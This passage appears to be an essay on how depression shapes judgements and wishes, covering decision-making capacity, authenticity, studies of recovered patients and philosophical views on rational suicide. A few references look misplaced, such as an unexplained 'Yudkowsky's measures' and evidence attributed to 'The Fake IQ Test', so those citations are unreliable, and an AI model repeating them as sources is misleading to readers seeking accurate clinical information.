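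A helper can learn more by correcting the facts and asking again. Suppose Mara comes to accept that her pupils do as well as anyone's and that her colleagues like her. If she stops thinking she is worthless, the judgement rested on her mistaken beliefs. If she immediately finds a new reason, such as having forgotten a friend's birthday, she probably reached the conclusion first and is looking for support. If she says she is worthless whatever the facts, her judgement is an evaluation, or perhaps a feeling that she expresses as one.

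The friend can't check Mara's standard against records, but can ask her whether a colleague with poor results and few friends would also be worthless. If Mara says no, she is applying a rule to herself that she rejects for others. That is an inconsistency she can recognise using her own values, though not a factual error. If she says yes, she has a harsh view of people in general, which she may have held for years.

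### Judging something good and not wanting it

Depression can change what people want without giving them any false beliefs. Mara may believe, correctly, that a walk with her friend would do them both good, and still have no wish to go.

Michael Stocker used cases like this in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) to challenge the assumption that people want things because, and as far as, they judge them good. He argued that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can remove a person's desire for something they still think is as good as ever. Michael Smith accepted this in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and proposed a weaker link, on which someone who judges an act right will have some motivation to do it unless they are practically irrational. If we extend Smith's view from right acts to good ones, Mara's lack of desire is a failure by a standard she accepts. Other philosophers deny this because they think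 judging and wanting are separate, so a person can do either without the other and make no mistake.

The distinction is useful to a helper whichever side is right. If Mara still thinks the walk would be good, a model of what she would want on reflection can include it without relying on anyone else's values. If she no longer thinks friendship is worth having, the model has no such judgement of hers to use. A helper should therefore ask her separately whether the walk would be good and whether she wants to go, and interpret her answers with some care, because she may call the walk "good" and mean only that other people would say so.

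A depressed person can also stop caring about their own future. Mara might accept that a doctor could help her but cancel the appointment because she doesn't care how she feels in the spring. Whether she is making a mistake depends on whether reason requires people to care about their future. *Capacity, value neutrality and the ability to consider the future* (Craigie, 2013) describes this old dispute. Economists often treat such concern as a preference like any other, and on that view someone who lacks it isn't reasoning badly. Thomas Nagel thought that reason does require it, because a person unmoved by their future has become dissociated from themselves as someone who exists over time.

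Derek Parfit and Galen Strawson give reasons to doubt Nagel's argument. Parfit holds that a person is connected to their later self by psychological ties, such as shared memories, character and interests, which can be weaker or stronger. The weaker these ties are, the less irrational it is to give little weight to the later self. Strawson holds that some people have little sense that their present self will still exist later, and that this is a normal way to live.

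Neither argument does much to justify Mara's indifference. She will probably be well within a year, and the well Mara will share most of her memories and many of her interests, so even Parfit's view gives her reason to care. Strawson's point applies to people who have always lived that way, whereas she made plans and kept appointments until a few weeks ago. Craigie prefers another defence of prudence, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people partly create a lasting self by making plans and sticking to them. Mara has stopped doing this, which may be part of what she has lost.

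### The sense that things could be otherwise

In *Psychiatric Euthanasia, Mental Capacity, and a Sense of the Possible* (2020), the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe describes a change that affects more than any single desire. He argues that people ordinarily experience things as offering possibilities, as when a thirsty person sees a glass on the table as something to drink from. An academic who loses his career finds that the train to work, his office and his books no longer matter as they did, but he can still remember and imagine things mattering that way. In some severe depression, the person can no longer experience a whole kind of possibility, typically the possibility that anything in their life could change for the better.

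Ratcliffe denies that a depressed person's sense of permanence is a belief such as "I will never recover". One person he quotes was told that the pain would pass, and says this was true but unbelievable at the time. Someone can therefore know that an episode is temporary and still experience it as permanent. Depression also affects memory and imagination, so a person may feel that nothing has ever been good. People are usually certain about one matter, such as whether to take a job, and have considered the alternatives. In depression, the certainty comes from being unable to consider any alternative, and it would be the same if the facts were different.

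An observer can easily confuse a mistaken belief with a change in what the person cares about. Someone who can't imagine recovering may give sensible reasons for refusing treatment, such as its cost and side effects, that played no part in the refusal. Ratcliffe's evidence is mostly questionnaire answers and memoirs, which can't show how common the experience is. He also claims that his interpretation of them is the only plausible one, which seems too strong, since some of the people who wrote them could be describing very firm beliefs.

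*Temporal inabilities and decision-making capacity in depression* (Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with seven people with severe depression and six with milder depression about a treatment decision each was facing. The severely depressed patients could manage time in many ways. One turned down a meeting because his wife was visiting that afternoon, and several said they hoped to recover. But when the interviewer asked them to picture life in six months or a year, they fell silent or said they couldn't, while the milder group could say what they hoped would change.

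One severely depressed patient said he had no future, and also that he expected "just more of the same". He wanted the interview to end so that he could rest and have a shower. Owen and colleagues suggest that he could see a future, but not one in which any treatment outcome was better than another. He still had preferences about the rest of the afternoon and could act on them. Four psychiatrists read the transcript and agreed that he could decide whether to take part in research but not whether to accept treatment. The study was very small and relied on the researchers' interpretation of what patients said.

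If Mara has lost this sense of possibility, imagining that she "knew more" won't restore it. She may already know that most episodes end within a year. Asking "Do you hope to get better?" is a poor test because she could say yes just to be polite. A helper would learn more by asking what she would do on an ordinary Saturday if she were well. Ratcliffe adds that other people can widen or narrow what seems possible, so her answer may depend on who asks.

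### The test of decision-making capacity

Doctors face a practical version of this problem when a depressed patient refuses treatment. In many countries, they may override the refusal only if the patient lacks decision-making capacity. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, set out an influential model by the American researchers Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, which consists of four abilities:

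- expressing a choice;
- understanding the relevant information;
- appreciating what that information means for one's own situation;
- reasoning with it to compare the options.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, has a similar list: understanding the information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating a decision. People have these abilities to different degrees, but the judgement has to be yes or no. It applies only to the decision at hand, so someone can lack the capacity to decide about treatment but still have the capacity to decide who visits them.

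Appreciation is the ability most relevant to depression. A patient may be able to repeat that a drug helps half the people who take it but not accept that it could help her. Grisso and Appelbaum count this as a failure of appreciation whether a thinking problem or an emotional state causes it.

Hindmarch and colleagues searched for everything published on depression and capacity up to February 2012, and found 17 papers. Seven were ethical analyses, mostly of individual cases, and several of these identified appreciation as the ability that depression damages. The other papers measured capacity, and the results depended on who was judging and how:

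| Patients | How the researchers measured capacity | Share impaired or lacking capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 92 psychiatric inpatients | Low score on at least one of three abilities | 23.9% |
| 67 psychiatric inpatients | Clinical judgement based on a structured interview | 31% |
| 96 inpatients referred for electroconvulsive therapy | Physician's own judgement | 21.9% |
| 35 psychiatric inpatients | Various cutoffs for low scores | 2.9% to 20% |
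| The same 35 | Physician's own judgement | 2.9% |

These figures come from hospital patients, and even among them most had capacity. In the group of 92, 12% scored low on appreciation, 7.6% on reasoning and 5.4% on understanding. Severity seems to matter, but perhaps only at the upper end. In a group of 64 inpatients, most of them depressed, a more severely depressed mood was strongly linked to a lack of capacity (g = 1.25). *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment* reports no significant link among moderately depressed outpatients. Depressed inpatients were more likely than those with schizophrenia to regain capacity within a month, so a judgement made on admission can soon be outdated.

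Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the standard interview misses some impairment. In one study of 40 severely depressed patients, nobody scored below the middle of the scale for appreciation. The concept of appreciation came from American court cases about refusing antipsychotic drugs, where the usual problem was a delusion or not knowing that one was ill, whereas depressed patients often know they are ill. Under the scoring rules, an assessor can give a patient zero when severe depression strongly influences her denial that treatment could help, but the rules don't specify how to recognise this influence.

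### Patients who understand but don't care

Psychiatrists have traditionally doubted depressed patients' decision-making capacity only when the patients have delusions or other psychotic symptoms. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* traces this to a nineteenth-century view that depression affects the mood and not the mind. Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues disagreed in *Beyond Cognition* (1991) because they had seen patients who understood a drug's risks and benefits but failed to appreciate the benefits.

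In 1997 the philosopher Carl Elliott argued that a severely depressed person who volunteers for a risky experiment may understand the risks, and appreciate that they apply to her, but not care what happens to her. He thought a person must have some minimal concern for her own welfare to be accountable for such a choice, and that without it the choice reflects the illness. Critics replied in *Protecting subjects and fostering research. Striking the proper balance* that he sometimes seemed to forget how widely depression varies in severity. Hindmarch and colleagues add that low self-esteem is common and doesn't remove anyone's capacity, and that Elliott doesn't explain how low self-esteem differs from a lack of minimal concern. They also think "appreciation" may be broad enough to include caring.

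In 2002 the psychiatrist Abraham Rudnick described a patient who accepted that she was depressed and that more treatment might help. She refused it because she no longer cared how things turned out, and her refusal followed logically from that. She could pass the four-part test, but Rudnick thought the test left out whether a person's preferences are coherent, including whether they fit what the person wanted when well. He proposed that doctors respect a refusal that matches the patient's earlier wishes, and treat the depression first if it doesn't match or nobody knows what those wishes were. This works best for people who have been ill before and said what they would want, but it risks treating every change of mind during an episode as a symptom.

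Coherence can also mislead in the other direction. *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Gough, 2025) describes people with anorexia nervosa who chose to lose weight before they fell ill and still endorse that choice. Over time, the desire to lose weight changes their other wishes to fit it. Some who have to choose between losing weight and staying alive give up the wish to live. Their wishes are then consistent, but only because one desire has overridden the rest, which Gough calls "tyrannical coherence".

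Gough's main example is anorexia, but he believes the same thing happens in depression, and Mara's wishes show how it could. Suppose that next month she no longer feels torn between wanting to feel better and wanting to ask nothing of anybody. She has decided that she doesn't need to get well, because other patients deserve the doctor's time more. Her volition would then be less muddled by Yudkowsky's measures, but that would be no reason to trust it more.

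Gough proposes that a person decides autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any given feeling, desire or value on the decision. Such a state is suspect if it stays fixed whatever else she learns or wants, and if it also either reshapes her other wishes or drives her to act in ways that are exhausting to resist. Being unable to resist differs from refusing to. Gough is vegan and doesn't expect to change, but he could easily eat meat if he decided to. The test can be hard to apply, because Mara may not know whether she could accept help, and someone watching her refuse can't see whether she is unable or unwilling.

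Gough also starts by assuming that doctors should not accept treatment refusals from the patients he describes. Jonathan Pugh, whose theory of autonomy Gough criticises, leans towards accepting them, so someone who agrees with Pugh has less reason to add Gough's condition.

### The danger of calling a value a symptom

Classifying people's values as symptoms makes it easy to dismiss their disagreement. If Mara says she no longer cares about promotion and a helper takes this as evidence of depression, the helper can discount anything she says in defence of her view. To guard against this, English courts have warned that a patient's refusal of treatment may reflect "a difference in values rather than an absence of competence".

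The legal record gives some support to the worry. Gough cites research that found no recorded case in which a court decided that someone with anorexia had the capacity to refuse treatment. If courts assessed each person individually, we would expect them to find capacity in at least a few cases. Patients with emotionally unstable personality disorder report the opposite problem, that doctors assume they have capacity and then don't offer them treatment. In both cases, courts or doctors seem to infer capacity from the diagnosis instead of assessing the person.

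Craigie argues that the law can't fully avoid this problem. Judging a decision by the person's wishes at that moment protects unusual choices, but it would also mean accepting whatever someone with bipolar disorder wants during a manic episode. Judging it by the person's wishes over time would prevent that, but an assessor would then have to decide how much a person ought to care about their future, which is itself a value judgment.

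Depression can also cause changes that the person has good reason to keep. A lawyer who loses all interest in her work may realise that she only did it to please her parents, and be glad, once she is well, that she left. Similarly, someone who expects little from a new treatment after five have failed may have learned this from experience. Ratcliffe would reply that a person can be right about her prospects without having judged them, if she would have felt equally certain after one failure or none. A helper can ask her what would change her mind. Someone who has judged her prospects should be able to answer, for instance by naming evidence that a drug works in people who did not respond to the earlier treatments.

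### Which outlook is her own

People often put the question in terms of authenticity, asking whether the depressed or the well outlook is really the person's own. In *Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity* (2014), Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope showed that many people with a mental disorder ask this about themselves. Their evidence was mainly about bipolar disorder and anorexia. Some people saw the disorder as part of who they were, while others saw it as something separate. Erler and Hope argued that endorsing a trait isn't enough to make it authentic, and that an adequate account of authenticity needs some idea of a true self.

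The main theories disagree about whether Mara's wish to ask nothing of anybody is her own. On an account based on the work of Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it, and Mara does want to have hers. Pugh requires the desire to fit her other preferences and beliefs, and it fits well with her belief that she is worthless. John Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it arose, provided that nothing distorted her reflection. But the helper was already trying to find out whether depression distorts her reflection. Other writers count any feeling that a psychiatric disorder causes as inauthentic. That would settle the matter if we knew what caused Mara's wish, but it would also make the lawyer's realisation about her career inauthentic.

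Appealing to Mara's true self doesn't settle it either, because we would first have to know which of her wishes belong to that self. We can't tell by how long she has held them, since a person who has been depressed since she was twelve has had a depressed outlook for longer than any other. We also can't tell by which outlook is happier. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good, and that their own values affect this judgment. A helper who admires generosity and ambition will therefore tend to find them in the "real" Mara.

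Erler and Hope may still be right that the idea helps people who are working out who they want to be. If Mara says "This isn't me", she is disowning her current outlook, and a helper should take that seriously. When somebody else says it about her, it mostly reflects what they like about her.

### Signs to look for

A helper can instead look for particular signs. Here they are for Mara's wish to ask nothing of anybody:

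| | Suggests that the episode produced it | Suggests that she has come to value it |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | It appeared within weeks of her low mood | She had it years ago, or reached it gradually for reasons she can give |
| Response to evidence | She holds to it whatever happens and gives up other wishes to fit it | She would relax it if it hurt people she cares about |
| Long-held commitments | It conflicts with them, and she can't say why she dropped them | It fits them, or she can explain what changed |
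| Her own account | She says it isn't like her, or wishes she still wanted company | She has thought about it and stands by it |

Onset is the easiest of these to find out, but a divorce or bereavement can cause both a depressive episode and a real change of priorities in the same month. An episode that builds slowly also has no clear starting date to compare with.

Evidence rarely changes anyone's deepest values, so Mara's firmness in refusing help shows little by itself. It is more telling if she can't describe what accepting help would be like, or if she gives up one wish after another to protect her wish to refuse it. A conflict with her earlier commitments is informative only if she had time to form some while well. It may be informative here because she has taught for years and presumably tells struggling pupils to ask for help.

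The episode may shape her own account, but a helper who ignores what she says for that reason has decided the question in advance. Her account is most reliable when it goes against her present mood. If she says she wishes she still wanted to see her friends, the helper doesn't need a theory of her true self to know that she objects to the change.

The signs can also conflict because part of the wish is old and part is new. Mara may have admired her grandmother's independence since childhood, but never cancelled a doctor's appointment for its sake until this winter. In that case the ideal is hers by every sign in the table, but we still need to explain why it now outweighs everything else she wants.

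## What people say about their depressed judgements after they recover

If Mara recovers in the spring, her friend can ask whether she still thinks she was right to cancel the doctor's appointment. Her answer would be the best evidence anyone can get of what she thinks when well, which is what a helper is trying to model. Researchers have collected such answers in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

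Researchers can ask someone the same question during an episode and again afterwards. If the answer changes, the earlier one probably depended on the episode, or on something else that changed in the same months. The change doesn't show which answer was better.

Researchers can also ask recovered patients whether other people were right to overrule them. A patient's approval shows what she thinks of the treatment, but it is much weaker evidence about the judgements behind her refusal. Mara might be glad that her friend drove her to the doctor and still believe, perhaps correctly, that her pupils learn less than her colleagues' pupils.

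Finally, researchers can ask people who are well how others should treat them in a future episode. Their answers are the most direct evidence on what to do when a person's depressed and well outlooks conflict, though people give them only from the well outlook.

### Wishes about life-sustaining treatment

Most before-and-after evidence on preferences concerns whether older people would want life-sustaining treatment, such as resuscitation or a ventilator, if they were seriously ill. Doctors may act on these preferences years after a patient states them, so it matters whether depression affects them.

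Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994), in *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, interviewed older people with major depression when they entered a psychiatric ward and again when they left. Most patients did not want more treatment after they recovered, but 11 of the 43 who completed the study (26%) wanted clearly more. On admission, these eleven had been more severely depressed and more hopeless than the others, and a psychiatrist had judged them more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits.

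*The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy* (Lee and Ganzini, 1994) compared older veterans on medical wards, 50 with depression and 50 without. The depressed patients' preferences for life-sustaining therapy did not change significantly on average, whether or not they recovered.

Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996), in *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*, got a different result from 22 patients of an Australian service for older people. They asked the patients whether they would accept seven treatments in each of two imagined illnesses, one with a good chance of recovery and one with an uncertain chance. The 18 patients whose symptoms eased accepted 6.4 of the 14 at first and 9.6 afterwards.

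| | Ganzini and colleagues | Lee and Ganzini | Hooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed patients interviewed twice | 43 | 34 of 50 | 22 of 25 |
| Severity | Mild to severe | Mild to moderate | Mostly moderate |
| Time between interviews | 24.5 days on average | Up to 6 months | 88.5 days on average |
| Result | 11 wanted clearly more treatment | No significant change | Average rise of 3.2 treatments among the 18 who improved |

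Definitions and timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ganzini and colleagues counted an increase only when a patient wanted at least three more of 14 treatments, so the average improved patient in the Australian study would only just have qualified. Hooper and colleagues suggest that wishes may take longer to recover than mood does, so 24.5 days may have been too short. The 26% is a share of all 43 patients, only 24 of whom were in remission at discharge. If all eleven patients who wanted clearly more treatment were among those 24, the share among remitted patients was 46%.

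However, Hooper and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of their patients' wishes might have changed anyway. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older Americans not selected for depression. Over eight years, 700 of them (12%) changed their minds about limiting treatment in a living will.

Lee and Ganzini did have a comparison group, and its members' wishes were steadier than the depressed patients' on everything except resuscitation. So the depressed patients were changing their minds, but not consistently in one direction. Owen's forecasts were similarly inaccurate without being biased. A helper can't correct such wishes by assuming the person would accept a fixed amount more treatment when well, and would do better to ask again later, as Lee and Ganzini advise.

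Depressed people don't always want less treatment, either. A clinical review on MDedge describes a study by Garrett and colleagues of more than 2,500 people over 65 with chronic illnesses, in which the depressed patients wanted more treatment than the others. The study compared depressed people with other people, so it can't show how depression changed anyone's wishes. But it counts against assuming that a depressed person will want more treatment after recovering.

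The evidence gives little reason to replace a mildly depressed person's stated wishes with those of an imagined well self, but good reason to expect some wishes to change when a severely depressed and hopeless person recovers. The studies conflict on moderate depression, which Hooper and colleagues recommend treating before acting on a refusal. The patients whose wishes changed had also misjudged risks and benefits, so accurate information might have changed some of those wishes before recovery, but nobody tested this. All three studies relied on imagined illnesses, so their results may be a poor guide to what people choose when they are really ill.

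### Attitudes that rise and fall with mood

The Dysfunctional Attitude Scale measures something closer to "I am worthless". People rate their agreement with 40 statements on a seven-point scale, so totals run from 40 to 280. One statement, "If I fail at work then I'm a failure as a person", is close to the standard Mara judges herself by.

Miranda and Persons (1988), in *Dysfunctional Attitudes Are Mood-State Dependent*, induced a sad or an elated mood in 43 women and measured their dysfunctional attitudes before and after. These attitudes fell after the elated mood and rose after the sad one, although the rise was not statistically significant. Women who had been depressed in the past reported more dysfunctional attitudes than other women did, but only if they were in a low mood when they answered.

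Two years later, Miranda, Persons and Byers (1990), in *Endorsement of Dysfunctional Beliefs Depends on Current Mood State*, tested 47 depressed patients twice within 24 hours, when their mood was usually best and when it was usually worst. Their average score for dysfunctional attitudes was 133 at the best time and 148 at the worst. The patients were in the same episode both times, so the difference came from mood or something that goes with it. Among 41 other people who were not currently depressed, attitudes followed mood in the 14 who had previously had an episode but not in the 27 who had never had one. Miranda, Gross and colleagues (1998), in *Mood matters*, reported again that inducing a negative mood activated these attitudes in vulnerable women.

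In *State-Dependent and Trait-Like Characteristics of Dysfunctional Attitudes*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) gave a Chinese version of the Dysfunctional Attitudes Scale to 172 patients with major depression and 159 healthy people, then treated the patients with antidepressants for six months. Only 92 patients stayed in the study until the end. The average score of the 74 in remission had fallen from 156 to 138, which closed about 60% of the gap with the healthy group's average of 125.

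The Fake IQ Test gave little evidence that depressed people hold themselves to higher standards, but these patients did score higher on perfectionism, and only about half of that difference disappeared when they recovered. If Mara's standards are unusually demanding, recovery may lower them somewhat but still leave them higher than most people's.

The patients in the 1990 study moved 15 points within a day, and Liu and colleagues' patients moved 18 points over six months. The two groups differed in language, country and severity, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a helper who wants to hear something closer to how a person thinks when well can start by asking at the time of day when she feels best.

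Miranda and colleagues think the link with mood arises because vulnerable people hold these beliefs all the time but report them only when their mood is low. In their studies, people in a good mood denied having the beliefs. On this view, a recovered Mara who says she never thought failure makes a person worthless would be sincere but wrong about herself. Alternatively, the beliefs themselves may come and go with mood, in which case she would be right about what she believes now.

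Miranda and colleagues proposed testing this by putting patients in a sad mood after treatment. They predicted that the beliefs would return in people who had recovered through other treatments, but less so in people who had had cognitive therapy. Until someone settles the question, a helper shouldn't assume that a recovered person's account of her beliefs is complete.

### Approval of decisions that others made

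Psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London interviewed 200 of 350 consecutive admissions in 2006 and 2007, and judged that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. About a month later they interviewed 94 of the 115 again. Thirty-five had regained capacity, and 29 of them (83%) said that the doctors who decided for them had made the right decisions.

The doctors had used legal powers to admit 21 of these 35 patients. Seventeen of the 21 agreed that the decisions were right for them, and only two disagreed.

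The 83% approval rate covers fewer than a third of the patients who had lacked capacity. Of the 59 who had not regained it, 49 were able to answer and 20 of those approved. Of all 94 patients interviewed the second time, 49 (52%) approved.

The test of capacity partly selects for agreement, which weakens the argument that only the 83% matters because the other patients were still too ill to judge. A patient who still denies that she was ill, or that the treatment could have helped her, may fail the test on appreciation, and she is also unlikely to approve of the treatment. The psychiatrists assessed capacity before asking for approval, so a patient's answer about approval could not influence the assessment, but the two questions still overlap.

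The time since admission may also matter. Priebe and colleagues interviewed many British inpatients a year after an involuntary admission, and only 40% thought it had been justified. They didn't assess whether the patients had regained capacity, so the two results are hard to compare.

The Maudsley patients also had a mixture of illnesses, including psychosis and mania, and the decisions were about medication and hospital. The study supports the claim that most people who recover from a severe episode accept that someone else needed to decide for them. It provides little evidence about whether they came to see their earlier opinions of themselves as mistaken.

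### What well people ask for in advance

Someone who has been ill and recovered can write a psychiatric advance directive, which sets out how others should treat them next time. A *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, goes further by telling doctors to treat the person even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, but German law does not.

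In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Bipolar disorder involves episodes of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, and usually of depression too. Of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with it, 719 (77%) thought self-binding statements were a good idea, 120 were unsure and 90 were against.

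The researchers then read the reasons that 565 of these people gave:

| | In favour (463) | Unsure (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I am unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking when unwell is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical worries about writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Most supporters of directives described a clear shift from sound to unsound thinking, and some described wishes to die that they disowned when well. One opponent said people have a right to make decisions while ill, even bad ones. Others worried that a directive would be out of date by the time anyone used it. One person who valued their manic episodes as happy and productive feared that psychiatrists would press them to accept treatment for mania, but called severe depression by far their most destructive state.

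Only 5.6% of the people who received the email completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and people interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to respond. The question also began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. The 77% is therefore better evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want this than that most do.

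The survey's results apply only partly to depression. Respondents had episodes of depression as well as mania, and several wrote about both. But Gergel and colleagues chose bipolar disorder because severe episodes recur and often take away decision-making capacity, which returns on recovery. Most depressed inpatients keep this capacity, and many people with depression never have a second episode to plan for. The survey is most relevant to people with severe, recurrent depression who have noticed the same change in themselves in each episode.

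For such a person, an advance statement is better evidence than a survey average. If Mara had written after an earlier episode, "When I say I don't want to bother the doctor, take me anyway", a helper would know what she thinks of this particular wish. Whether the helper should follow her instruction would also depend on how badly off she is now and what following it would involve.

### Whether the recovered person is a fair judge

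A recovered person's good mood may distort her memory of the episode, as it may have done for the patients who denied their attitudes. Mara may forget how carefully she thought about a decision and remember only that she was ill. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what people say during an episode and showing it to them afterwards.

Recovered patients have also spent weeks with clinicians who describe their earlier refusals as symptoms. They may accept that description because it is right, or because everyone around them uses it. Those who reject it may stop attending and drop out of the results. In the Maudsley study, ten of the 21 people missing from the second interview had refused to be interviewed. Patients still in hospital could also expect that agreeing would shorten their stay, although the interviewers told them that their answers would not affect their care. Patients'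 answers could also be biased in the opposite direction, because they may find it hard to approve of doctors after weeks of arguing with them.

Approval can also be an effect of the treatment. In *The Long-Run Effects of Psychotherapy on Depression, Beliefs, and Economic Outcomes*, Bhat, de Quidt and colleagues (2023) followed up 775 depressed adults in India, some of whom had received a short course of therapy in two randomised trials. Four to five years later, the treated group was 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed. They were also less likely to see themselves as failures, and rated themselves as more patient and more altruistic. Because the trials assigned therapy at random, it probably caused these differences.

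Treatment can change the values by which people describe themselves, as well as their mood. Suppose that a treatment lifted Mara's depression and also left her more ambitious than she had ever been. She would judge the treatment by her new ambitions and would probably approve, but her approval wouldn't show that it had restored her old self. A helper could check this by comparing what she wants now with what she wanted before the episode. Researchers could also compare her with people who recovered without the treatment.

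In none of these studies did researchers ask depressed people to judge their well selves. Mara, who is depressed now, might say that when she was well last year she was smug and took other people's help for granted. If she later recovered and dismissed this judgement as a symptom of her illness, her depressed and well selves would each have rejected the other, and counting their opinions would not settle which one to believe.

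Some reasons favor giving the recovered person's view more weight. If Ratcliffe is right, someone in a severe depression may be unable to imagine how things seem when well, whereas a recovered person can usually remember something of how they seemed when depressed. Mara will also probably spend more of her life well than depressed. And many depressed people want to be rid of their outlook while they still have it, in which case the depressed person and the recovered person agree.

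None of this holds for everybody. Someone with mild depression may fully understand both outlooks, and some people with bipolar disorder recover and still defend how they thought when ill. A better study would ask the same people, when ill and again when well, to judge decisions they had made in each state. If they rejected the same decisions both times, that would be much stronger evidence than approval given in only one state.

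### Four candidates for the well self

So far "the well Mara" could mean any of four people:

- the *earlier self*, who is Mara as she was before the episode;
- the *remitted self*, who is Mara as she will be in remission;
- the *never-ill counterfactual*, who is Mara as she would be now if she had never been depressed;
- the *average healthy person*, a composite of people without depression.

A helper can learn how a person thought before her depression from her letters, decisions and friends. Miranda and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Lewinsohn and colleagues, which found that people who later became depressed had not shown more dysfunctional thinking beforehand than people who didn't. This is evidence that her earlier thinking was not already distorted by depression. But her earlier views go out of date. If Mara's mother died in the autumn, last year's Mara had no settled view about how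 to live without her.

The remitted self knows about the autumn, and she is the only one of the four selves whom researchers can question about the episode. But during a first episode Mara hasn't recovered yet, so a helper has to predict what her remitted self will be like. If she has recovered from depression before, what she said then is the best available clue. The studies of attitudes suggest that she will keep some traces of the depressed outlook, and what she values may depend partly on how she was treated.

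Nobody can observe the never-ill Mara. The nearest evidence is the 13-point gap between Liu and colleagues' remitted patients and their healthy group, which has two possible explanations. The illness may have left the patients with a "scar", a term that *Implicit and Explicit Self-Esteem in Current, Remitted, Recovered, and Comorbid Depression* (van Tuijl, Glashouwer and colleagues, 2016) uses for a lasting loss of self-esteem that may make another episode more likely. Or the patients may always have been more inclined to think this way, in which case a never-ill Mara would be too. The 1981 finding suggests a scar, unless people already had the attitudes but didn't report them because they were in a good mood. A never-ill Mara would also lack anything worthwhile that Mara learned from being ill, such as more patience with struggling pupils.

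The average healthy person is the easiest comparison to measure but the least relevant to Mara. Healthy people vary a lot, and many overrate themselves a little. If scores in Liu and colleagues' healthy group are normally distributed, about 32% of healthy people hold these attitudes more strongly than the average remitted patient, and about 12% hold them more strongly than the average patient in an episode. A helper who moved Mara to the healthy average could remove attitudes she would have even in perfect health.

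If the earlier self and the remitted self agree, a helper can be fairly confident, because their weaknesses differ. Treatment can't have shaped the earlier self's views, and the remitted self's views aren't out of date. Suppose that Mara accepted help with her classes two years ago, when she broke her wrist, and that after a previous episode she said she regretted having refused help. Neither fact alone would be strong evidence that she would accept her colleague's offer if she were well, but together they make it likely.

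Someone who has been depressed since the age of twelve has never been a well adult whose views they could compare with their current ones. They may also have less of an underlying healthy self-view. Researchers distinguish *explicit* self-esteem, which people report on questionnaires, from *implicit* self-esteem, which researchers infer from how quickly people link themselves with good or bad words. *Review of Abnormal Self-Knowledge in Major Depressive Disorder* describes evidence that people whose chronic depression began late had low explicit but normal implicit self-esteem, while those whose depression began early were low on both. This evidence comes from one study, and findings on implicit self-esteem vary a good deal, but it is still a reason not to assume that recovery would reveal confidence that had been there all along.

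A helper can start with how such a person thinks in her better hours and weeks, since attitudes can change a lot within a day. The helper can also ask which parts of her outlook she would be glad to lose. If she says that she hates being afraid of her friends but likes living quietly, the helper has a reason to discount the fear but not the liking for a quiet life. Where she has no view, assuming she wants what an average healthy person wants would be a guess based on other people.

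A woman who recovers from depression for the first time at forty has no earlier set of wishes to return to. Her approval of the treatment still counts, but no one can check it against what she wanted before she was ill. She may need some months to find out what she likes, so it makes sense for a helper to favour choices she can reverse, such as taking leave from a job instead of resigning.

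## Wishes to die and the dispute over rational suicide

Recurrent thoughts of death are a symptom of depression, so a helper trying to work out what a depressed person wants may have to respond to a wish to die. "Rational suicide" is the contested claim that such a wish can rest on sound reasoning and accurate beliefs. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and the law in several countries now depends partly on the answer. Mara can correct a helper next term if they misjudge whether she wants help with her classes, but nobody can correct a mistake about a wish to die once the person has died. Any reader in distress can contact a crisis line or an emergency service now, without settling these arguments first.

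### Hume, Kant and Szasz

David Hume wrote *Of Suicide* in the 1750s, but it did not appear in English until 1777, after his death. He argued that suicide could be a crime only if it breached a duty to God, to other people or to oneself, and that it need not breach any of them. People alter the course of nature whenever they divert a river, he pointed out, and nobody thinks they are usurping God's role. He thought that someone who dies stops doing good to society but does it no harm, and that age, sickness or misfortune can make a life worse than not existing.

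Hume's last point, that nobody ever threw away a life worth keeping, matters most for depression. He thought the natural fear of death was too strong for small motives to overcome. If someone who seemed to have a good life died by suicide, he concluded that they must have had an "incurable" gloominess that spoiled every enjoyment. He was therefore treating the act as proof that the life was not worth living. But most depressive episodes end within a year, so gloom that spoils every enjoyment may be temporary. He also greatly underestimated the harm to family and friends.

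In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a man whom misfortune has brought to despair but who can still reason. The man considers ending his life out of self-love, because he expects more pain than pleasure if he goes on living. Kant argues that this principle couldn't be a law of nature, because self-love exists to keep people alive, and a nature in which it also destroyed life would contradict itself. He adds that the man would be using himself merely as a means to a bearable condition, when a person should always be treated as an end.

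Many philosophers find the first argument weak, since a feeling could preserve life in most circumstances and not in others without contradiction. The second is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on whether the man's forecast is accurate. Even if he knew that his future held more pain than pleasure, Kant would think it wrong for him to kill himself for that reason.

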